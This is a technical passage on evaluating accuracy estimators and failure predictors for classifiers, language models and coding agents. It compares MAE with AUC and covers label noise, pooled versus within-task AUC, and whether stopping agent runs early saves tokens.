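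The same arithmetic shows why sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy. If only 90% of the negative answers are right, the classifier has missed 80 cases instead of 40. Its accuracy is then 88%, 4 points below the estimate, but its sensitivity is 160/240, or 67%, which is 13 points below the estimate.

Flühmann and colleagues tested this on three public collections of chest x-rays, each with 112,000 to 223,000 images. They trained a classifier for each of three conditions on each collection and ran it on the other two. The next table shows the errors of their version of ATC alongside those of MOVAL on the seven collections of skin images. For the skin images, all metrics except accuracy are averages over up to seven classes. AUC here means the classifier's own AUC for telling the classes apart.

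| Metric being estimated | MAE, chest x-rays | MAE, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Sensitivity | 10.5 | 23.0 |
| Precision | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| F1 score (combines the two above) | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| AUC | 7.4 | 14.7 |

In both studies the error for sensitivity was several times the error for accuracy. Part of the sensitivity error for skin images probably comes from noise in the measured sensitivities. One of the seven collections contains only two images of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, and three of basal cell carcinoma. A sensitivity measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so no estimator could be expected to predict it accurately. Flühmann and colleagues had far larger collections and only two classes, but their error for sensitivity was still almost four times that for accuracy.

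Estimates of precision can be far off even without a distribution shift. On held-out images from the same collection as the training data, unadjusted confidence had an average error of 2.4 points for accuracy and 47.1 for precision. The versions of ATC and difference of confidences reduced the error for precision on these images to below 1 point, because they learn from validation data that match the test data. On images from another collection, every method had an error of at least 14 points for precision. Li and colleagues advise treating an estimate of precision as only indicative when the positive class is very rare or its frequency has changed, and confirming it on a modest labelled sample.

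A change in disease prevalence causes a different problem. Flühmann and colleagues drew test sets in which between 5% and 95% of patients had fluid around the lungs, against 38% in the original data. Accuracy, precision and F1 score all change with prevalence, and every estimator misestimated all three as prevalence moved away from 38%. Sensitivity doesn't change, because the classifier still finds the same proportion of the sick. The simplest estimators, which substitute validation sensitivity for accuracy in the usual formulas and treat positive and negative predictions alike, came closest for sensitivity. The trivial reference would have matched or beaten them, since the sensitivity measured before deployment was correct at every prevalence.

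## Measuring how well failures are ranked

With $n_F$ failures and $n_H$ non-failures, AUC is the share of the $n_F \times n_H$ pairs in which the failure ranks below the non-failure. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this share is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure for comparing two groups by rank. That gives a quick way to compute it. Sort all cases from the lowest score to the highest, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and add up the numbers of the non-failures to get $R_H$. Then

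$$\text{AUC} = \frac{R_H - n_H(n_H+1)/2}{n_F\,n_H}$$

In the five-batch example, the estimates in ascending order are 70% (failed), 76% (healthy), 78% (failed), 84% (healthy) and 90% (healthy). The healthy batches have ranks 2, 4 and 5, so $R_H = 11$ and the AUC is (11 − 6)/6 = 5/6, as before.

Each failure is paired with every non-failure, so in a test with ten failures, each one determines a tenth of the AUC, even if there are thousands of non-failures. The AUC therefore depends heavily on which cases count as failures, how many there are, and whether their labels are right.

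### The failure event and the failure limit

The phrase "error detection" can refer to different events. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an early step with a wrong one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell the altered problems from the unaltered ones. The probes reached an AUC above 0.98 on all five model variants. The same probes had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53, close to guessing, for predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. For this second test, an altered problem counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong but solved the unaltered version. The models solved at most 31% of the unaltered problems, so there were few such failures and the second set of AUCs is imprecise,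 but the gap is far too large for imprecision to explain. Readers who want a warning about wrong answers need the second AUC and would be misled by a report that gave only the first.

When outputs are right or wrong by degree, the tester also has to choose a limit below which an output counts as a failure. Mim (2026), in *Beyond Ground Truth*, trained a network to outline teeth on X-rays and compared two quality scores on 500 test images. The baseline was the network's confidence. The proposed score, HUS-QA, combines confidence with the sharpness of the outline's edges and the connectedness of its parts, and penalizes outlines of implausible size. An outline counted as a failure if its Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, was below 0.70, a limit Mim took from the literature. Mim repeated the calculation with four other limits.

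| Dice limit | Failures | Non-failures | AUC of confidence | AUC of HUS-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 110 | 390 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 145 | 355 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 187 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 241 | 259 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 343 | 157 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

HUS-QA is the better score at every limit. Confidence is worse than guessing at a limit of 0.60 and slightly better than guessing at 0.80. Mim attributes the low values to cases where the network finds almost nothing. The network then labels nearly every point in the image as background with very high confidence, so an almost empty outline can have a confidence of 99.96%.

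The counts in the table may explain why the AUC rises with the limit. Raising the limit from 0.60 to 0.80 turns 233 middling outlines from non-failures into failures. Suppose that confidence ranks the 110 worst outlines below the 157 best in 35% of pairs, the same rate as in the first row. It must then rank the middling outlines below the best in about 65% of pairs to reach the AUC of 0.55 in the last row. On that assumption, confidence helps somewhat to tell middling outlines from good ones but is misleading about the worst. Reversing the score because of the 0.35 would give an AUC of 0.65 at the lowest limit but 0.45 at the highest.

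It makes sense to report the AUC at the limit the application requires and at a few limits on either side, with the number of failures at each. An AUC that is stable across limits on one dataset may not be stable on another. Mim deliberately used a mediocre network, and a better one might produce fewer of the almost empty outlines that make confidence look like such a poor estimator.

### Sampling error

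Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. Writing $\theta$ for the AUC,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_F-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_H-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_F\,n_H}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random failures both rank below the same random non-failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random failure ranks below two random non-failures. The formula includes them because pairs that share a case are not independent. The two expressions are exact for exponentially distributed scores and approximate for others.

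For an AUC of 0.80 from 10 failures and 90 non-failures, $Q_1 = 0.667$, $Q_2 = 0.711$ and $\theta^2 = 0.64$. The numerator is 0.16 + 9 × 0.0267 + 89 × 0.0711 = 6.73, the denominator is 900, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.00748} \approx 0.086$. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.97, so the true AUC could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

| Failures | Non-failures | Standard error at an AUC of 0.80 |
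|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.027 |

Adding 900 non-failures to the first row barely improves the precision, which is limited by the ten failures. This is a serious problem for batch-level AUC. If one batch in ten fails and each batch needs 400 labels, even the first row requires 40,000 labels.

Comparisons between two estimators are somewhat more precise than this suggests when both score the same cases, since a failure that is hard to rank for one is often hard for the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes this into account through the correlation $r$ between the two AUCs:

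$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2}$$

Suppose a second estimator has an AUC of 0.70 on the same 100 cases, with a standard error of 0.096. If $r = 0.6$, the standard error of the difference is 0.082, compared with 0.129 if the estimators were scored on separate sets of cases. The observed difference of 0.10 is still only 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to establish which estimator ranks failures better. Statistical software can do these calculations, such as Stata's *roctab*, which uses a method by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson by default and Hanley and McNeil's on request.

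These formulas treat the cases as independent, but ten attempts at the same task are not independent, and neither are eight estimates from the same radar recording. A common remedy is to resample whole tasks or recordings at random with replacement many times, recompute the AUC for each resampled set, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

### Wrong correctness labels

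An instance-level AUC also needs a label for every answer, and for free text the labels are themselves uncertain. Researchers often label a language model's answers automatically, by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer or by asking another language model to judge it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language*, derived what happens when a share $p$ of the labels is wrong at random and right and wrong answers are equally common:

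$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = \theta(1-2p) + p$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an AUC of 0.80 falls to 0.74, an AUC of 0.70 falls to 0.66, and an AUC of 0.50 does not change. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, point out that AUC falls the most for the best estimators. A perfect estimator would score 0.90, so label noise can hide the differences that a comparison is meant to measure. Amit et al. avoid this problem by generating tasks, such as matrix multiplications, for which a program can compute the correct value of every element.

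The loss is much larger when failures are rare. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula that also covers unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

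$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})(a + b - 1)$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the labelling procedure flips 10% of all labels at random. It labels 90 of the wrong answers as wrong, but also 90 of the right ones, so $b$ is only 0.5. Of the 820 answers it labels right, 810 are right, so $a$ is 0.988. The factor $a + b - 1$ is then 0.488, and a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.65. If only 2% of labels were flipped, it would still be measured as 0.75. Someone who rechecks a sample of each kind of label can estimate $a$ and $b$, then solve the formula for the true AUC.

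Random label errors shrink the distance of every estimator's AUC from 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data the estimators keep their order. The order may change if the label errors are related to the scores. Santilli and colleagues found that both can depend on answer length. Long answers tend to have low word overlap with a short reference, so a correct answer in a full sentence may be labelled incorrect. A common confidence score, the probability of the whole answer, also falls with length because it is a product of one probability per token. When a long correct answer is labelled incorrect and gets a low score, the score's AUC rises.

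To see how much this matters, they computed the AUC of eight scoring methods on four language models' answers to four sets of questions, changing only the labelling procedure. This changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, which doesn't assess correctness, was competitive with the proper methods when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when language models judged the answers. The language models' judgments also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers, which is a good reason to trust the ranking based on them over the other.

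Researchers can therefore make a method look good by choosing how answers are labelled. For each of 14 scores, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the labelling procedure that favoured it most and counted how often the score was then among the three best. For the probability of an answer's least likely token, this share rose from 12.5% to 50%. They propose computing the AUC with several judges and averaging the results. With a single judge, the choice of judge alone could give the AUC a standard deviation of 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

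Averaging makes the result steadier, but each of the averaged AUCs is still too close to 0.5, and mistakes that all judges share remain. Some of these come from errors in the reference answers. For example, a question in a widely used quiz collection asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at" instead of "(Wild) cat". Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the scoring method, since its errors would then affect both the correctness labels and the scores. Where possible, it's better to use tasks with an exact check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests.

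### Hard tasks and bad runs

Even with many failures and perfect labels, an AUC can mislead if the test mixes easy and hard tasks. This is particularly clear in work on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. A run can be long and costly, so researchers have built monitors that predict from the first part of a run whether it will fail. Their published AUCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94. These are typically pooled AUCs, calculated over runs of many tasks together. The within-task AUC compares failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model.

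Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Now give every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a failure score of 0.9, without looking at the runs at all. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, so 100 pairs:

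| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| easy task | hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| easy task | easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| hard task | hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |

The pooled AUC is 90/100 = 0.90. All runs within a task have the same score, so the within-task AUC is 0.50. The score identifies the hard task perfectly but doesn't help in deciding whether to stop a particular run.

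In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{cross}}$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.18 because there are only two tasks. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added. In a collection with ten runs of each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that $w$ was 0.07%. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking every same-task pair in that collection correctly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would rise by 0.0003, which is too little to notice.

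The same thing happens inside long answers. Amit and colleagues scored individual elements in the outputs of more than 50 language models. When elements from all outputs are pooled, ranking correct elements of easy outputs above wrong elements of hard ones raises the AUC. When they compared only elements of the same output, many models had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.70, so the scores were often of little use for finding the wrong element in a particular matrix.

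### What monitors of coding agents pick up

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUC on about 164,000 recorded runs, mostly of coding agents. Repeated attempts at the same task by the same model made the within-task comparison possible. Their largest collection holds 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. They trained a monitor on features of the run so far, such as message length, error count and repetition, and tested it on tasks left out of its training data. For comparison, they computed a difficulty score, which is the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task.

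| Information used | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty score, no information from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The difficulty score has by far the highest pooled AUC, even though it uses nothing from the run. It needs past attempts, which a new task doesn't have, but simpler information known in advance can also rank failures well. On a collection with 17 models and 134 tasks from ten fields, the task's field and difficulty tier gave a pooled AUC of 0.826. Monitors that used the run had pooled AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75 on the same collection, and within-task AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

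The table also shows that the runs contain some information, and more at later checkpoints. Since short runs drop out before the later checkpoints, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. But in 67,074 runs of a stronger agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUC stayed at about 0.66.

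Other people's monitors did no better, so weak features are not the whole explanation. EarlyEval, a published early-prediction system, reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen runs before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUC was exactly 0.50 then, and it stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Probes of the agents' internal activations averaged about 0.51 on two other models. The same probes recovered run length almost perfectly, so the probing method is unlikely to be at fault.

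Another system, Automata, shows how the choice of evaluation points can inflate AUC. Its developers had evaluated it after fixed fractions of a run, such as the first quarter. The end of the first quarter can't be located until the run is over, and its position reveals the run's final length. The reconstructed system had an AUC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run.

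Failures of weaker models seem easier to spot. Across the 17 models, within-task AUC fell as capability rose (a rank correlation of −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in many ways besides capability, so this is only an association. Still, it gives little reason to expect a monitor tested on an old agent to work on its successor.

### The precision of a within-task AUC

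Only tasks with both successes and failures contribute to within-task AUC, so a value near 0.5 doesn't prove that a monitor has no signal. If a model solves a task with probability $q$, then $r$ attempts include at least one of each with probability $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For a task that the model solves 90% of the time, this probability is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten.

For a score unrelated to the outcome, the within-task AUC varies around 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for its standard deviation, which can be written as

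$$\sigma_0 = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{u} m_u\,(r_u + 1)}, \qquad M = \sum_{u} m_u$$

where $r_u$ is the number of runs for each combination $u$ of task and model, and $m_u$ is the number of failed runs times the number of successful ones. With the two tasks from the example, $\sigma_0$ is 0.23, so almost any result would be compatible with guessing. With 200 such tasks it falls to 0.023, and with 200 tasks that the agent solves five times in ten, to 0.014. For the probes on one of the models, the researchers had 142 usable tasks. They could rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53.

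### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

Most public collections contain only one attempt per model and task, which rules out a true within-task comparison. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), which shares an author with the study above, uses data of this kind. Seven recent models each tried once to resolve each of 500 reported software problems, or issues, and 994 of the 3,492 runs with known outcomes failed. In 99.66% of the resulting 494,109 pairs tested, the two runs were on different issues.

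Monitors were trained on the text of the runs up to a certain step and compared with scores that use nothing from the run. One such score, issue difficulty, is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue. Another, model identity, is the model's failure rate on the training issues. The table covers the 2,840 runs that were still going after 20 steps. It splits the pairs of runs on the same issue by whether the generally weaker or the generally stronger model failed.

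| Score | Pooled AUC | Same issue, all pairs | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Run length and model identity | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.756 | 0.373 |
| Monitor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Monitor, whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

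The last two columns suggest that the monitors' AUC of about 0.61 on the same issue mostly reflects which model produced the text, not whether the run is going wrong. A monitor that detected runs going wrong should score above 0.5 whichever model failed, but these do well when the weaker model failed and worse than guessing when the stronger one did.

Adding the monitor's score to issue difficulty and model identity should then improve the ranking very little, and there was no measurable improvement. For the monitor in the last row, the pooled AUC changed by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). For all 18 versions of the monitor, including some with a small fine-tuned language model, the change was statistically equivalent to zero, meaning within 0.02 either way.

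The right response to an alarm depends on why the run failed. If the issue is too hard, it makes sense to stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, it makes sense to switch to another one, and if the run merely went badly, trying again helps. Shi and Assunção give a simple example with equal numbers of easy issues, which an agent solves 90% of the time, and hard issues, which it solves 10% of the time. Nine in ten failures then occur on hard issues. A score that reflects only difficulty has a pooled AUC of 0.90, but it flags the failures on hard issues, where a second attempt would work only 10% of the time, and misses those on easy issues, where a second attempt would work 90% of the time.

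Real agents have enough bad runs for a monitor to detect, so a lack of variation between runs can't explain the low within-task AUCs. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 issues, differences between attempts by the same model accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and issue difficulty for 53%. Less than 5% came from one model being better at particular issues, so choosing a model for each issue by its past runs gained only 0.09 percentage points over always using the better model.

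### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

To find how high a monitor's within-task AUC would have to be for the monitor to save money, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picks a task, draws one of that task's ten recorded runs at random, and subtracts the tokens that run used from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task is finished. The result is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

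Round-robin, which works through the tasks in turn, solved 53.0 of 500 tasks on average with 2 million tokens and the model Qwen3.6-35B. Ranking the tasks by another model's success rate, divided by the average number of tokens per run, solved 166.6. A more flexible policy, which updates its estimate of each task's success rate after every attempt, solved 162.0. The upper reference, which used the true success rates, solved 172.9. Information about tasks therefore helped a great deal, but not all of the gain came from predicting success, because every policy except round-robin also used the average number of tokens each task takes, which would be unknown for a new task.

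The researchers then let a monitor stop runs after five turns. They set its threshold on 250 tasks and tested it on 250 others with a second model, Laguna-XS.2. For stopped runs, they counted only the tokens used up to that point. A policy that stopped runs but didn't choose between tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the flexible policy, depending on the budget, and no more than round-robin. With the monitor added, the flexible policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

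In simulations of monitors with a chosen within-task AUC, stopping runs began to help at an AUC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the simulated monitor's errors were concentrated on hard tasks. On the runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens.

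These thresholds are specific to particular collections and budgets, and a replay can't show how an agent would behave if someone intervened. Monitors that wait longer may also do better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues mention a system that raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, with reported token savings of 15% to 20%. But the experiment shows that a pooled AUC of 0.9 is very weak evidence that stopping runs will be worthwhile.

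### When pooled AUC is the right measure

Pooled AUC is nevertheless the right measure for choosing between tasks. Someone deciding which tasks to attempt on a limited budget wants to know which are likely to succeed, and it doesn't matter whether the score predicts this from the difficulty of the task or from something else. The same holds for an editor who can check only 50 of a language model's answers to 1,000 different questions. The model gave one answer per question, so any two answers the editor chooses between belong to different questions.

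The comparison still has to include a score based on difficulty alone. If a question's topic or length ranks the answers as well as an elaborate estimator, the editor doesn't need the estimator. For agents, this means reporting the pooled AUC for both the estimator and a difficulty score, and also the estimator's within-task AUC if anyone intends to stop or repeat runs.

An estimator of batch accuracy can have a high AUC even if it can't detect when accuracy falls at a particular hospital. Suppose an estimator covers twenty hospitals for a year, with one batch per hospital per month, and three of the hospitals have old scanners on which the classifier usually fails. An estimator that only recognizes old scanners will have a high AUC over all 240 batches. It is useful for deciding which hospitals need new equipment or a different classifier. To find out whether the estimator would detect a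 drop in accuracy at one hospital in June, the tester has to compare its estimates for months when the classifier failed at that hospital with those for months when it didn't.

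## Why a good result on one metric does not imply a good result on the other

AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, and MAE depends only on their distances from the true accuracies. An estimator can therefore be far off on every batch and still rank the batches perfectly, or be fairly close on average and rank them no better than chance.

### Splitting the error into an offset and a remainder

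Let the offset $\beta$ be the bias, the mean signed error over all batches. Each batch's error is then the offset plus a remainder $r_b$:

$$\hat{A}_b - A_b = \beta + r_b$$

The estimate for batch $b$ is therefore $A_b + r_b + \beta$. Adding the same $\beta$ to every estimate doesn't change their order, so AUC depends only on $A_b + r_b$.

MAE depends on the offset as well. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so MAE is at least $|\beta|$. And since $|\beta + r_b|$ is never larger than $|\beta| + |r_b|$, there is also an upper limit:

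$$|\beta| \;\le\; \text{MAE} \;\le\; |\beta| + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}|r_b|$$

The five batches from the first section had true accuracies of 92%, 88%, 81%, 68% and 60%, and the last two counted as failures. The table compares the original estimates with three invented alternatives.

| Estimator | Estimates for batches 1 to 5 (%) | Offset | Mean absolute remainder | MAE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
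| Original | 90, 84, 76, 78, 70 | +1.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.83 |
| Truth minus 15 | 77, 73, 66, 53, 45 | −15.0 | 0 | 15.0 | 1 |
| Always 78% | 78, 78, 78, 78, 78 | +0.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| Compressed | 79.4, 79.0, 78.3, 77.0, 76.2 | +0.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1 |

An estimator that subtracts 15 points from every true accuracy has the worst MAE in the table but a perfect AUC. One that always answers 78% has a lower MAE, 11 points, even though its answers carry no information about which batches failed.

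A large remainder doesn't have to spoil the ranking either. The compressed estimator keeps only a tenth of each batch's distance from 78%, so its estimates vary little, but they still rank the batches in the right order. Its MAE is only 1.1 points better than the constant estimator's.

The mean squared error splits exactly into the squared offset and the variance of the remaining error. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) uses this identity to compare predictions of medical and other risks. The original estimator has a mean squared error of 49 (in squared points), of which the offset contributes 3. Another 15 comes from compression, because the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the true accuracies. A straight-line correction could remove that 15. Even the best such correction would leave the other 31, and batches 3 and 4 would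 still be in the wrong order.

MAE cannot be split exactly in this way. Subtracting the offset of 1.8 from the original estimates raises their MAE from 6.2 to 6.6, because subtracting the median error, not the mean, minimizes MAE.

### Where a common offset comes from

An offset often comes from something all the estimates share. Difference of confidences, for instance, subtracts the same validation gap from the mean confidence of every new batch. If the accuracy measured from the validation labels happens to be 2 points too high, every later estimate is 2 points too high, however many batches there are, but the ranking of the batches doesn't change.

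*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in a related problem, estimating many models' scores on a benchmark from a small sample of its questions. If the sample is easier than the whole benchmark, the estimates for most models are too high. The paper calls the mean signed error across models the common shift and notes that, for every possible sample, MAE is at least as large as the absolute value of this shift.

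They also calculate that if every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$ between their scores on the questions, the standard deviation of the common shift for $M$ models is $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}$ times its value for a single model. With a correlation of 0.25, adding models cannot reduce it below half the single-model value. To reduce the shift, they draw many samples of questions and keep the one on which a few cheap models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool. With a tenth of the questions kept, this lowered the average MAE over 44 text benchmarks from 3.2 points to 2.7.

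### Offsets that differ between groups

An offset is harmless to AUC only if it is the same for all batches. Suppose batches 2 and 4 come from one hospital and batches 3 and 5 from another, and an estimator is 15 points too low on all four. It has an MAE of 15 and an AUC of 1. Now someone corrects the estimates for the first hospital only:

| Batch | Hospital | True accuracy | Estimate before | Estimate after |
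|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (healthy) | first | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 4 (failed) | first | 68% | 53% | 68% |
| 3 (healthy) | second | 81% | 66% | 66% |
| 5 (failed) | second | 60% | 45% | 45% |

Half of the estimates become exact and none become worse, so the MAE falls from 15 points to 7.5. But the AUC worsens from 1 to 3/4, because the first hospital's failed batch (68%) now ranks above the second hospital's healthy one (66%). The ranking within each hospital is still perfect.

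The same thing happens with scores for single answers. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports 66 reversals, in which one score beat another on every task but had the lower AUC when the tasks were pooled. Adjusting the scores separately for each task, without changing any ranking within a task, removed all 66 reversals, so they had come from differences in score level between tasks.

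### Ten answers and the cancellation of errors

The two metrics can diverge even more easily at instance level, because the accuracy estimate is the mean of the scores, and very different sets of scores can have the same mean. Suppose eight of ten answers are right. A correctness predictor that scores every answer 0.8 estimates the accuracy at exactly 80%, but its AUC is only 0.5, because each of the two wrong answers ties with each of the eight right ones and all 16 tied pairs count one half.

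Another predictor scores every right answer 0.5 and every wrong answer 0.3. All 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUC is 1, but the estimated accuracy is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3)/10 = 46%, which is 34 points below the true 80%. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) warn of this possibility in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* and report a score that ranked answers well but missed the accuracy by 7.2 points.

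To see why the errors cancel, let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error of the accuracy estimate is then the mean of the errors of the individual scores:

$$\hat{A} - A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)$$

When a model gets eight of ten answers right, scoring every answer 0.8 makes the eight right answers each 0.2 too low and the two wrong ones each 0.8 too high. These errors sum to −1.6 and +1.6, so they cancel and the accuracy estimate is exact. If the right answers score 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.3, the errors sum to −4.0 and +0.6, and the estimate, averaged over ten answers, is 34 points too low. Errors can't cancel this way in AUC, because a wrong answer ranked above a right one counts against it however the other answers are scored.

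An estimator can get the accuracy exactly right even if it scores every wrong answer above every right one. If right answers score 0.78 and wrong answers 0.88, the mean score is again 0.80, but the AUC is 0.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use this cancellation to explain why their accuracy estimates can be good even for models whose individual answers they rank poorly. They conclude that the estimate depends on calibration and not on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, an estimate can be accurate on a single batch without calibration. The scores of 0.78 and 0.88 are badly calibrated, since every answer scored 0.88 is wrong, but their mean still equals the true accuracy. Kirsch and Gal found the same weaker condition for the agreement method, which gives the right figure whenever predicted and true accuracy are equal on average. But if the two are equal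 by luck in one batch, there is no particular reason to expect them to be equal in the next, whereas calibration on the new data guarantees it, apart from sampling noise.

A model can also be well calibrated when its failures are predictable. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error is zero. Anyone who looked at the questions could learn to spot the failures, but the confidence score can't identify them because it is the same for every answer.

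### What happens when the accuracy changes

It would be a mistake to conclude that ranking single answers has nothing to do with estimating accuracy. Let $\mu_R$ be the mean score of right answers and $\mu_W$ the mean score of wrong ones. The accuracy estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \mu_W + (\mu_R - \mu_W)\,A$$

If the means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ stay the same from batch to batch, the estimate changes by $(\mu_R - \mu_W)$ times the change in true accuracy. The next table shows this for the three predictors when accuracy drops from 80% to 50%.

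| Score for right answers | Score for wrong answers | Instance-level AUC | Estimate at 80% accuracy | Estimate at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 46% | 40% |
| 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 | 80% | 83% |

The constant score gives an estimate of 80% both times, which is exact when the accuracy is 80% and 30 points too high when it is 50%. The scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give estimates that are too low both times, but these estimates fall when the accuracy falls, so they would rank a series of such batches correctly. With the reversed scores, the estimate rises when the accuracy falls.

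A predictor's estimates can also follow the accuracy even if its scores don't rank answers within a batch. Suppose it scores every answer in an easy batch 0.9 and every answer in a hard batch 0.5, and the accuracies are 90% and 50%. The AUC within each batch is 0.5, but both accuracy estimates are exact. The equation still holds, but its coefficients vary because $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ change together from one batch to the next. An instance-level AUC near 0.5 within batches therefore does not prove that the batch estimates are bad.

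### What a small error guarantees

Some of the information in MAE does carry over to the ranking, provided there is a limit on every single error. Suppose every estimate lies within $e$ points of the truth, and batch 1 is more than $2e$ points more accurate than batch 2. Then

$$\hat{A}_1 \;\ge\; A_1 - e \;>\; A_2 + e \;\ge\; \hat{A}_2$$

so the estimates put the two batches in the right order. If every failed batch is more than $2e$ points below every healthy one, the AUC is 1.

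In the five-batch example, the worst healthy batch (81%) and the best failed one (68%) are 13 points apart. If no error reached 6.5 points, the AUC would have to be 1. But the largest error is 10 points, so the correct order is guaranteed only for pairs more than 20 points apart, which is four of the six. The estimator also orders one of the other two correctly.

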